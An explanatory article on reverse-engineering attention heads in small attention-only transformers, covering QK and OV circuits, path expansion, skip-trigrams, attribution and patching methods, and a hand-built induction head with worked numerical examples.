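# Reverse-engineering attention heads in small transformers, and how it is taught

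## What an attention head computes, and what it means to reverse-engineer one

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs by studying its weights and internal activity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, Anthropic, December 2021) compares this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. The paper applies the idea to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, starting with transformers of two layers or fewer. An earlier project, the Distill Circuits thread, attempted the same for InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Its methods did not carry over directly because image networks of that kind contain nothing like an attention head.

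Reverse-engineering an attention head means explaining which tokens it reads from, what it writes when it reads them, and how the rest of the model uses the result, then supporting that explanation with evidence from the weights and from experiments. Most people learn to do this from a small set of worked examples, and most of the examples below are used as course exercises.

### From a token to a prediction

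Given a text, a decoder-only transformer such as a GPT model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. This section follows the last token, "in", of the prompt "The Colosseum is in".

The model first looks up the vector for the token "in" in its embedding matrix, W_E, which holds one vector for each vocabulary entry. In most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained, this vector has 768 numbers. It is the initial value of the residual stream at that position, a running vector that each layer reads and adds its output to. Every other token in the prompt has its own residual stream.

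The next layer is an attention layer, the only kind that moves information between positions. Each of its heads reads from the streams at the current and earlier positions and adds its output to the current one. An MLP layer follows and works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, usually four times as long, and passes each number through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length, and adds it to the stream. Large models repeat this pair of layers many times; GPT-3 has 96 pairs.

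Finally, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the last state of the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total to yield probabilities. A model that has learned the relevant fact will give "Rome" a high probability. *TRANSFORMER EXPLAINER* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser tool that runs GPT-2 live, so a beginner can watch these steps on any text.

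Since layers only ever add to the stream, its final state is a sum, and the logits are a sum too:

logits = W_U (embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs)

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) derives several of the field's methods from this equation. The equation is an idealisation, because real models also rescale the stream before each layer uses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the additive form schematic but still useful for showing that many components contribute to one shared vector.

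### Inside one head

A head has four weight matrices. At each position i it computes a query, W_Q x_i, and at each position j up to i it computes a key, W_K x_j, where x_i and x_j are the residual vectors. The dot product of query and key is an attention score, and a softmax over the scores gives weights that sum to one. The full table of weights is the attention pattern, A. The head then computes a value, W_V x_j, for each position, averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the average by W_O to get the vector it adds to the stream. Elhage and colleagues collapse all this into one line:

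h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x, with A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

Here x is the whole table of residual vectors, one per position. The symbol ⊗, a tensor product, means that the two matrices act on different sides of that table: A mixes positions, while W_O W_V transforms each position's vector without regard to the others. (Working implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the head's width, which the formula leaves out.)

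In this form, W_Q and W_K matter only through their product, and the same is true of W_O and W_V. The first product, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and the second, called the OV circuit, determines what it writes. Because each query, key and value has 64 numbers, both products are 768-by-768 matrices of rank at most 64, so a head can carry information from at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions from one position to another.

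A small example shows the two circuits at work. Let the stream have two numbers per position and let the head's queries, keys and values be single numbers. The text is "cat and the". W_Q picks out the second number of a vector and W_K the first. W_V takes the first minus the second, and W_O writes the result into the first slot and its negative into the second. At the last token, "the", the query is 1, and the rest follows:

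| Token | Vector | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value | Output if the head attended only here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.665 | 2 | (2, −2) |
| and | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| the | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The head's output is the average of the last column, weighted by attention, which is (1.24, −1.24). Adding it to the stream at "the" changes (1, 1) to (2.24, −0.24). Suppose the unembedding reads the logit for "cat" off the first number and the logit for "and" off the second. The head has then turned a tie into a lead of 2.48 for "cat". If those were the only two candidates, the probability of "cat" would rise from 50 to 92 per cent.

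Reversing the sign of W_Q makes the query −1, swaps the weights on "cat" and "and", and changes the output to (−0.49, 0.49), which favours "and". The last column of the table doesn't change. Attending and writing are separate in that the QK circuit sets the weights, and once a token has a given weight, its effect depends only on the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment in which they run a model once to record its attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has no MLP layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

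The third row of the table shows that a token can receive attention without contributing to the head's output. The head gives "the" almost a quarter of its attention, but the value there is zero. Similarly, when no token matches, real heads often attend to a default token whose value vector is small, which is why Elhage and colleagues scale the weights in their diagrams by the length of the value vector. The example is unrealistic in giving its two slots fixed meanings. In a real model, one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing any prediction, so the stream's individual coordinates need not mean anything.

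A layer usually has a dozen or more heads. The original 2017 transformer paper stacks their results into one vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix, which is fast but hides each head's separate contribution. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products gives the same output. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so none can depend on another in the same layer. Heads in later layers can depend on the outputs of earlier ones, which makes two-layer models harder to interpret than one-layer models.

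### What the early work left out

The 2021 paper studied attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues chose these models because earlier work on image networks had not dealt with attention, and because they had had much less success understanding MLP layers, which they called a major weakness. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads in a full model interact with them, so an attention-only analysis can explain less than the remaining third.

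They suspected that superposition was part of the difficulty. A feature is a direction in a model's internal space that represents one recognisable property of the input or output. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The pressure towards superposition comes from the number of neurons that must communicate through the same residual stream. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier MLP layers have in total about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers have about as many again.

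The other simplifications matter less. Biases are constants that a layer adds to its output, and a model can do without them if one dimension of the stream always holds the number 1. Layer normalisation is the rescaling mentioned above. Before a layer reads a residual vector, the model subtracts the vector's average, divides by its spread and applies learned weights. The subtraction and the learned weights are fixed, so researchers can fold them into the neighbouring matrix. The division varies with the text, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a changing scale factor on everything that passes through that point. They accept that this makes contributions routed through different layers hard to compare.

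The remaining model's residual stream is exactly the sum of its token embeddings and its heads' outputs. Researchers still train such models for that reason, as in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025).

### The dispute over attention as explanation

People studied attention patterns well before anyone multiplied out the matrices. Elhage and colleagues trace the practice to visualisations by Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe a 2019 study in which Clark and colleagues found heads that link verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") and pronouns to the people they refer to. Patterns like these made it tempting to treat the attention weights as the reasons for a prediction.

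Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that assumption. One of their models judged a film review negative while attending mainly to the word "waste". They constructed a different set of weights that fell on "was", and the prediction did not change. Across their datasets, attention also correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the output.

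Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the substitute weights didn't come from a trained model, because Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for an alternative separately for each text. A second explanation also doesn't refute the first, since attention might offer one explanation among several. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave various sets of weights to a simpler classifier that saw each word without its context. When the task was to spot diabetes in hospital records, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.753 with the originally learned weights, 0.404 with uniform weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The learned weights evidently held some information about which words matter.

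The debate mostly concerned BiLSTMs, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, and neither side was testing transformers. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and has a single attention mechanism. By the time it attends to a word, the vector at that position already contains information about the word's neighbours. Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed much more closely with importance in a simpler model without this mixing. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.65, compared with 0.37 for the BiLSTM.

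That contrast fits the account Elhage and colleagues later gave of attention-only transformers. Researchers can interpret a head directly when it reads plain token embeddings and writes straight to the logits. This doesn't work when the head reads what earlier heads have written, because its attention pattern shows which position it read from but not where the information there came from.

### Three tools and their limits

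Researchers who want to know what a head contributes to a prediction have three basic methods.

The method that takes the least work is direct logit attribution, which measures the head's direct effect on the logits. Multiplying the head's output by a token's column of the unembedding matrix gives the amount the head adds to that token's logit. In the toy example, this is +1.24 for "cat" and −1.24 for "and". The method is closely related to the logit lens, which a writer using the name nostalgebraist introduced on the forum LessWrong in 2020. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer, while direct attribution applies it to one component's output. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so the informative quantity is usually the difference between two logits,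 such as "Rome" minus "Paris".

Direct attribution misses any effect a head has through later components, and it assumes that what the head wrote survives to the end of the model. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a head for which this assumption is false. In a four-layer model, six third-layer heads together erased about 90 per cent of what one first-layer head had written. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct attribution indicated that the first-layer head favoured "bottom" over "top". The result hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the prompt. This is one head in one model, but it shows that a large direct effect needs a second test.

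Ablation means removing a head and measuring what changes. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on a different text. A large drop in performance shows that the model was relying on the head, but not what it was using the head for, since the head may carry several kinds of information and ablation removes them all. Zero ablation can also push later layers into states that never arise in normal use, because zero has no special meaning in a network.

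Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because later components often compensate for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite an estimate that this self-repair restores about 70 per cent of the missing effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components appear to repair the loss because they stop opposing the missing signal, not because they switch on as backups. In four models of seven to nine billion parameters, they gradually reduced the signal from the main components behind true-or-false judgements. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those had been opposing the signal before it was reduced. The researchers had chosen the 81 because their weights were linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may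 not hold for components in general.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second while replacing one activation, such as a single head's output, with the saved version. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching components that track only those shared features doesn't change the answer. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead identify components that track the language.

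Copying an activation from a working run into a corrupted one (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, so denoising finds only the neuron. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. When two components do the same job, denoising can find both because restoring either one is enough, but noising only one has no effect, so neither looks necessary. Path patching refines the method by letting the copied activation reach only one chosen later component,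 which shows whether two parts of a circuit interact directly.

The choice of measure can also change the result. Raising a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences. Logit differences can mislead too, because a patch that merely damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement.

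Even a clear patching result holds only for the prompts, component size and measure that produced it. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) treats patching as evidence that a component contributes under one set-up, not as a full account of the algorithm. Patching also does not show where an ability resides. A component can matter simply because information from elsewhere passes through it. *Weight Patching* (2026) intervenes on weights instead of activations to separate the parts that hold a capability from the parts that only receive its effects.

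## A one-layer model: tables of word associations

The simplest model that Elhage and colleagues took apart has no attention layers at all. It looks up the vector for the current token and converts it straight into logits, so the whole model is a product of two matrices:

T = W_U W_E

T has a row and a column for every vocabulary entry. Its "Barack" column holds the logits for every possible next token when the current token is "Barack", whatever came earlier in the text. At best, training makes these logits reflect how often each token follows "Barack" in the training data. A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, so T is a table of bigram statistics. Because the softmax exponentiates its inputs, the ideal logits are the logarithms of the frequencies, plus a shared constant. If "Obama" followed "Barack" 90 per cent of the time and "Hussein" 5 per cent, the ideal gap between their logits would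 be ln(90/5), or about 2.9.

With 50,000 tokens, T has 2.5 billion entries, but every prediction passes through a vector of 768 numbers. Training therefore can't set each entry independently, and T only approximates the true bigram table. Despite the name "unembedding", W_U does not reverse W_E. If it did, T would be the identity matrix and the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

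A zero-layer model fails whenever the answer depends on earlier tokens. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Rabin Adhikari used sequences that contain one name once and another name twice, followed by a fixed marker. The correct next token is the name that appears once. The current token is always the marker, so the zero-layer model gave each of the six names in its vocabulary the same probability, about 17 per cent.

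### Multiplying out the layers

An attention layer lets earlier tokens affect the prediction. Let t be the text, written as a table that marks with a 1 which token stands at each position, and let W_OV be short for W_O W_V. A one-layer attention-only model then computes:

x₀ = W_E t

x₁ = x₀ + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) x₀

logits = W_U x₁

The sum runs over the heads h. Substituting each line into the next and multiplying out the brackets, just as a(1 + b)c becomes ac + abc, gives:

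logits = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E) t

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from an input token to the logits. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 13 terms. The first, the direct path, has the same form as the zero-layer model. The symbol Id indicates that it moves nothing between positions, so it can affect only bigram statistics. Its numbers differ from the zero-layer model's because the heads now account for some of the same regularities. The direct path is often left with the bigrams that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack Obama".

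In each head's term, the product W_U W_OV W_E is another table with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry. Its column for a token lists what the head adds to every logit when it attends fully to that token. A second table of the same size, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E (where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K), contains the attention score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax turns these scores into the pattern A^h. Elhage and colleagues use the names "OV circuit" and "QK circuit" for both these large tables and the smaller matrices inside them. The large tables are easier to read because their rows and columns stand for tokens.

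### Skip-trigrams

An entry in the QK table links the current token to an earlier one, and an entry in the OV table links that earlier token to a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these three tokens a skip-trigram, after the "skip-grams" of earlier research on word embeddings. A skip-trigram is usually written as source … current → next. It changes the next token's logit by the attention weight times the OV entry.

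Most heads in their one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* describes one of their examples, in which the source token is "perfect". The tokens "are", "looks", "is" and "provides" all attend strongly to it, and the head then mainly raises the logit of "perfect", with smaller increases for "super", "absolute" and "pure". The QK table restricts the copying to places where an adjective could plausibly come next.

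Some skip-trigrams reflect the way the tokeniser splits text. The name "Ralph" with a space in front of it is a single token, but without the space, as at the start of a paragraph, it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to the full name and raise the logit of "alph". This is as close as a one-layer model comes to the induction heads of two-layer models. Other skip-trigrams make sense only with outside knowledge, such as "Israel … K → nes", which reflects the name of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing puzzling skip-trigrams into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions.

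A few heads respond mainly to position, and one attends to either the current token or the one before it. The models encode positions as sets of sine waves and add these when computing queries and keys. Moving one position along rotates this encoding, so a head can favour the previous token if its QK matrix contains the right rotation.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives three kinds of token association from the leading terms of the training gradient. The first is the bigram. The second links interchangeable tokens, which tend to follow the same words, as nouns follow articles. The third describes a token by an average of the tokens that appear in its context, so it captures links between words that aren't adjacent. The second kind may help explain why a head that copies "perfect" also favours "super".

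### Testing a head for copying

The largest entries of a table show what a head does only in those cases, and the most striking examples may not be typical. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked for a single number that would show whether a head mostly copies, and used the eigenvalues of its OV table, M = W_U W_OV W_E.

An eigenvector of M is a weighted combination of tokens that M scales by a single number, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, an eigenvector might give plural words positive weights and singular words negative ones. With a positive eigenvalue, attending to plural words would raise the logits of plural words and lower those of singular ones.

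Two invented heads with a two-word vocabulary show both the idea and its weakness:

| Attended token | Head A adds to "cat" | Head A adds to "dog" | Head B adds to "cat" | Head B adds to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Head A copies, since attending to either word raises that word's logit more than the other's, and its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. Head B raises "cat" and lowers "dog" whichever word it attends to, which is not copying, yet its eigenvalues are also both positive, 2 and 1. This can happen when the eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other, and Head B's are almost parallel.

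The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. In an OV table, each diagonal entry is a token's effect on its own logit. Head B's diagonal entries are 4 and −1, so its eigenvalues add up to 3. All-positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues accept this limit and treat the test as strong evidence rather than proof.

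The evidence is still useful because a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues are unlikely to arise by chance. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues tested, 10 of the 12 heads were significantly copying by this measure, which agreed with what they saw when they read the tables. They also looked at the diagonal entries and at how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. All these measures gave similar results, but Elhage and colleagues didn't fully trust any of them as a definition of copying. In slightly larger models, some heads copy in a looser sense, taking a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of repeating a token.

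The test takes little compute even though M is large. The products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so one can split M into W_U W_O and W_V W_E, multiply them in the opposite order, and find the eigenvalues from a 64-by-64 matrix. Adhikari summarizes them in one score, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. The score is 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive and near 0 for a random matrix.

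A head can pass this test without helping the model predict the correct token, because the OV table doesn't determine where the head attends. Adhikari's one-layer model with a single head copied names, but it attended about equally to the two names in the input and gave each a probability of about one half, whichever was correct.

### "Keep in bay"

English has the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", often with other words after "keep". A head that has learned both will attend to "keep" from "in" and from "at", and its OV table will raise "mind" and "bay". Suppose the attention weight is 0.8 in both cases and the OV entries are both 2:

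| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| at | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

After "in", the head correctly adds 1.6 to "mind" but also adds 1.6 to "bay", and after "at" it wrongly raises "mind" along with "bay". If the attention from "at" were lowered to 0.4, both numbers in the second row would halve, but their ratio would stay the same. Elhage and colleagues call such errors skip-trigram bugs and often found them in their tables.

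This happens because the head represents a three-token relation as a product of two pairwise relations. If a is the source, b the current token and c the next one, the head's effect is f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c). Neither factor links b to c, so the head can't tie "mind" to "in" or "bay" to "at". For a vocabulary of 50,000, a full table of three-token relations would have 125 trillion entries, compared with 5 billion for the two smaller tables. The model has far too few parameters for either.

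One such bug probably worsens the model's predictions only slightly. Adding 1.6 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 5, so if "bay" had a probability of 1 in 100,000 after "in", it would rise to about 5 in 100,000. The direct path can also lower the logit of "bay" after "in" in all texts, which does little harm because "in bay" is rare. Elhage and colleagues didn't measure how much the bugs worsen the model's predictions overall.

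Later work showed that the limit applies to a single head, not to the whole layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the term "OV-incoherent" for sets of skip-trigrams in which several current tokens attend to the same source token but need different next tokens. Small models trained on more of these skip-trigrams than they had heads spread each one over at least two heads. The team interpreted this as a form of superposition, in which the same heads store several attention patterns. *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) studied a simpler model and reported that two heads can handle a large number of such skip-trigrams without error.

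For "keep", the method uses two heads. The first always attends to the current token, raising the score of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at", whether or not "keep" occurs in the text. The second attends to "keep" when it is present and then adds nothing. When "keep" is absent, the second head attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added. The increases therefore remain only in texts that contain "keep", and "bay" gains nothing after "in". Trained models divide the work less neatly, with each head handling some of the skip-trigrams. Anthropic was no longer certain that superposition was the right description.

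This solution makes the tables harder to interpret. Neither head has an OV entry from "keep" to "mind", so a search for the skip-trigram "keep … in → mind" would find nothing, even though the model implements it perfectly.

A different kind of layer can avoid the bug more directly. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) examines models whose MLP layers multiply pairs of inputs, so an attended token and the current token can jointly affect the prediction of the next one. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights for predicting a quotation mark corresponded to a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or a colon.

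### Competition for attention

The two-head solution works because attention weights must sum to one, so attention that the second head gives to "keep" is not available for the current token. For the same reason, the effect of a skip-trigram can depend on words outside it.

In the "keep" example, the weight of 0.8 means the exponentiated score for "keep" is four times the total for the other tokens, say 4 against 1. If the text also contains a word with an exponentiated score of 15, the weight on "keep" drops to 4/20, or 0.2, and "mind" gains only 0.4 instead of 1.6, even though both table entries for "keep … in → mind" are unchanged. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the attention pattern depends on all earlier tokens, but their description of the model as a bigram table plus skip-trigrams makes this easy to overlook.

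Competition also lets a one-layer model follow rules that no sum of skip-trigrams can express. Suppose every text contains "red" or "blue", then "up" or "down", and ends in "so". The next token is "yes" after red-up and blue-down, and "no" after red-down and blue-up. In a sum of skip-trigrams, each word adds a fixed amount to the lead of "yes" over "no". The two "yes" texts together contain the same words as the two "no" texts, so the leads must add up to the same total in both pairs. To follow the rule, the total would have to be positive for the "yes" texts and negative for the "no" texts.

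Two heads together can answer "yes" to "red up" and "blue down", and "no" to "red down" and "blue up". The first head attends to "blue" if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second word and writes "yes" for "up" and "no" for "down". The second head attends to "red" if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the second word and writes "no" for "up" and "yes" for "down".

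Trained models do use competition, at least on artificial tasks. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model with two heads. Each input contains two of the numbers 1 to 4, and each pair has a particular answer. One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, and the other head used the reverse order. The first head attended to 3 only when 2 was absent, so in that case it did not raise the answer for the pair 2 and 3. On a text containing 3 and 4, each head raised several answers, but the correct answer was the only one they both raised. A sum of skip-trigrams could also solve this task, for instance by giving extra weight to answers for repeated numbers, so the experiment does not show that the task requires competition.

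A single-layer model with two heads instead of one solved Adhikari's name task perfectly. Adding 1 for each of the first two names and subtracting 2 for the third would also give the right answer, so Adhikari's description of the task as beyond bigram and skip-trigram models is true only if the skip-trigrams ignore position. The trained model did something more complicated, in which one head's attention to the first two names shifted, on average, depending on which of them was repeated as the third name. In a one-layer model, one name's attention score can't depend on another name, so the shift must come from the softmax.

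### Whether the model is "fully understood"

Elhage and colleagues say they now understand the one-layer model in the way one might understand a giant linear regression by looking at its weights, or a large database by knowing what a query does. They write that no "algorithmic mystery" remains, but the model contains far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

Path expansion makes each table entry readable, but it produces too many entries for anyone to read them all. Reading the 2.5 billion entries of a single OV table at one per second would take 79 years. With two tables for each of 12 heads, plus the direct path, the expanded model has about 62 billion entries, nearly 800 times the original's parameter count. The tables contain much less information than their size suggests. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) describes them as low-rank factorisations of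 a giant table of behaviour, since each has a rank of only 64 or 128. But the numbers in the compressed form have no obvious meaning.

When the inputs to a linear regression are correlated, one coefficient can't be interpreted without the others. Similarly, a head may have a weight of zero for some skip-trigram because another head already handles it. Attention scores also can't be compared directly across current tokens, because adding the same constant to all the scores for one current token doesn't change its attention weights. A score of 5 from "in" to "keep" may therefore have a different effect from a score of 5 from "at" to "keep". Even in the OV tables, the size of a weight is an unreliable guide to its usefulness, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found large weights in a one-layer model that were useless or harmful.

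The comparison is exact only while the attention pattern is held fixed, and the pattern changes with the text. The path expansion remains correct because it includes the softmax, but each skip-trigram can't be treated as a separate fact with a fixed effect. For any particular text, a researcher can still calculate exactly how much each earlier token contributed to each logit through each head. Predicting which of the billions of entries will matter across ordinary text also requires knowing which words occur together, and the weights alone don't provide that information.

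## A two-layer model: the induction head

In a one-layer model, the attention score between two tokens depends only on the tokens themselves and their positions, not on the tokens next to them. Second-layer heads can use information about neighboring tokens because they read a residual stream that first-layer heads have already written to. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer attention-only models use this ability mainly to form induction heads.

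An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that came after it. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, gives the example of "James" in an interview on the podcast AXRP. The next token could be "Bond", "Cameron" or many others, but if "Bond" followed "James" earlier in the text, it is a reasonable guess now. A copying head in a one-layer model could also raise the logit of "Bond", but only if the model had learned to link the two tokens during training. An induction head doesn't need that link, so it also works for names that never appeared in the training data.

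### Building the circuit by hand

Anthropic published a set of exercises with the 2021 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online series of interpretability articles. The reader writes down each weight of the heads that carry out a given algorithm, which reveals any step that a verbal explanation would leave vague. One exercise is to construct a pair of heads that perform induction. In a small version, the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the model should predict B after the text "A B C A".

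The residual stream at each position has nine numbers, divided into three slots of three. The "this" slot holds the position's own token, encoded as (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 0, 1) for C. The "previous" slot is for the token before it, and the "next" slot is for the prediction. The embedding fills only the "this" slot, and the unembedding reads the three logits off the "next" slot.

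In the table of weights, I stands for the three-by-three identity matrix and 0 for a three-by-three block of zeros. The blocks follow the order of the slots, and ᵀ turns a row of blocks into a column.

| Matrix | First-layer head | Second-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | cS, applied to the position | [3I 0 0] |
| W_K | identity, applied to the position | [0 I 0] |
| W_V | [I 0 0] | [I 0 0] |
| W_O | [0 I 0]ᵀ | [0 0 I]ᵀ |

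The first-layer head is a previous-token head, so its queries and keys need only positions. Each position is a one-hot vector of four numbers that the model supplies to queries and keys. The matrix S = [0 1 0 0; 0 0 1 0; 0 0 0 1; 0 0 0 0] (semicolons separate rows) turns the vector for position 4 into the vector for position 3, and so on. If the constant c is large, each position gives nearly all its attention to the one before. The head then copies the earlier position's "this" slot into the current position's "previous" slot. At position 2, the stream becomes (0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0), which records a B preceded by an A.

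The second-layer head compares the "this" slot of the current position with the "previous" slot of every position up to that point. Its QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, is [0 3I 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 0], so the score is 3 when the two slots match and 0 otherwise. From the last A, only the position of B scores:

| Position | Token | "Previous" slot | Score from the last A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | empty | 0 | 0.043 |
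| 2 | B | A | 3 | 0.870 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.043 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.043 |

The attention weight on B is e³/(e³ + 3), or 0.87. With 10I in place of 3I, it would exceed 0.999. The OV circuit copies the "this" slot of each attended position into the "next" slot of the last position. This produces logits of 0.09 for A, 0.87 for B and 0.04 for C. These are so close that B's probability is only 53 per cent, but multiplying W_O by 10 raises it to 99.9 per cent.

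A real head needs a match score well above 3 because it has to pick out one token among many. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained take up to 2,048 tokens. In a text of that length, a single match with a score of 3 would receive less than 1 per cent of the attention if every other token scored 0. A score of 10 would give it 91 per cent.

The first A has no token before it. Because attention weights sum to one, a previous-token head at position 1 would have to attend to position 1 itself and would wrongly record an A before the A. The last A would then match position 1 as well as position 2. A start token in front of the text, such as the one Elhage and colleagues use, solves the problem if its value vector is zero. The table leaves this token out, and counting it would lower the weight on B to 0.83. Trained induction heads also attend to the start token by default when they find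 no earlier copy of the current token.

When the current token has appeared more than once before, the hand-built head matches every earlier occurrence. In "A B A C A", it divides its attention equally between B and C. In formal definitions of the task, the correct output is usually the token after the most recent earlier occurrence, which here is C. Adding a small bonus to the attention scores of later positions would break the tie.

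One-hot slots also take up far too much space for a real vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, three slots would need 150,000 numbers, while the stream has 768. Trained models have to give tokens overlapping vectors, so tokens with similar vectors partly match. Even toy models do this. For example, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) uses an induction model with 128 tokens and a stream of only 16 numbers to test a method for splitting up a model's weights.

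The division of labour in the hand-built pair is general. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLP layers are enough for basic induction. In its construction, too, the first layer needs only relative positions and the second needs only the similarity between tokens.

### Query, key and value composition

Elhage and colleagues call it Q-, K- or V-composition when a head's query, key or value depends on an earlier head's output. Nanda illustrates all three with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Suppose earlier components have marked "Tower" as a landmark in a European capital and as something in Paris, and the final "of" as a word that a city should follow. A later head uses Q-composition if its query draws on the information that a city should follow, and K-composition if its key draws on the landmark information. It uses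 V-composition if it copies "in Paris" instead of the word "Tower".

The hand-built circuit uses only K-composition. The second head's query (A) and value (B) come straight from the token embeddings, but the key at B's position is the A that the first head put there.

Expanding the attention score shows the same thing in symbols. Let e_i be the token embedding at position i and o_i the sum of what the first-layer heads wrote there. For a second-layer head at position i, the score for position j is:

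(e_i + o_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + o_j) = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK o_j + o_iᵀ W_QK e_j + o_iᵀ W_QK o_j

The term e_iᵀ W_QK e_j compares the two tokens directly, as in a one-layer model. K-composition corresponds to e_iᵀ W_QK o_j and Q-composition to o_iᵀ W_QK e_j, while o_iᵀ W_QK o_j involves both. With 12 first-layer heads, o has 12 parts, so the full expansion has 13 × 13 = 169 terms for each second-layer head.

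In the hand-built circuit, every term except the one for K-composition is zero. Since o_j is what the first head copied from position j − 1, that term equals e_iᵀ W_QK W_OV e_(j−1), where W_OV belongs to the first head. The product W_QK W_OV has 3I in its top left block and zeros elsewhere, so the term is 3 if the current token is the same as the token before position j. Elhage and colleagues write the general form as Id ⊗ A^(h₋₁) ⊗ W, where Id means that nothing moves on the query side, A^(h₋₁) is the pattern of the previous-token head on the key side, and W is the matrix that matches tokens.

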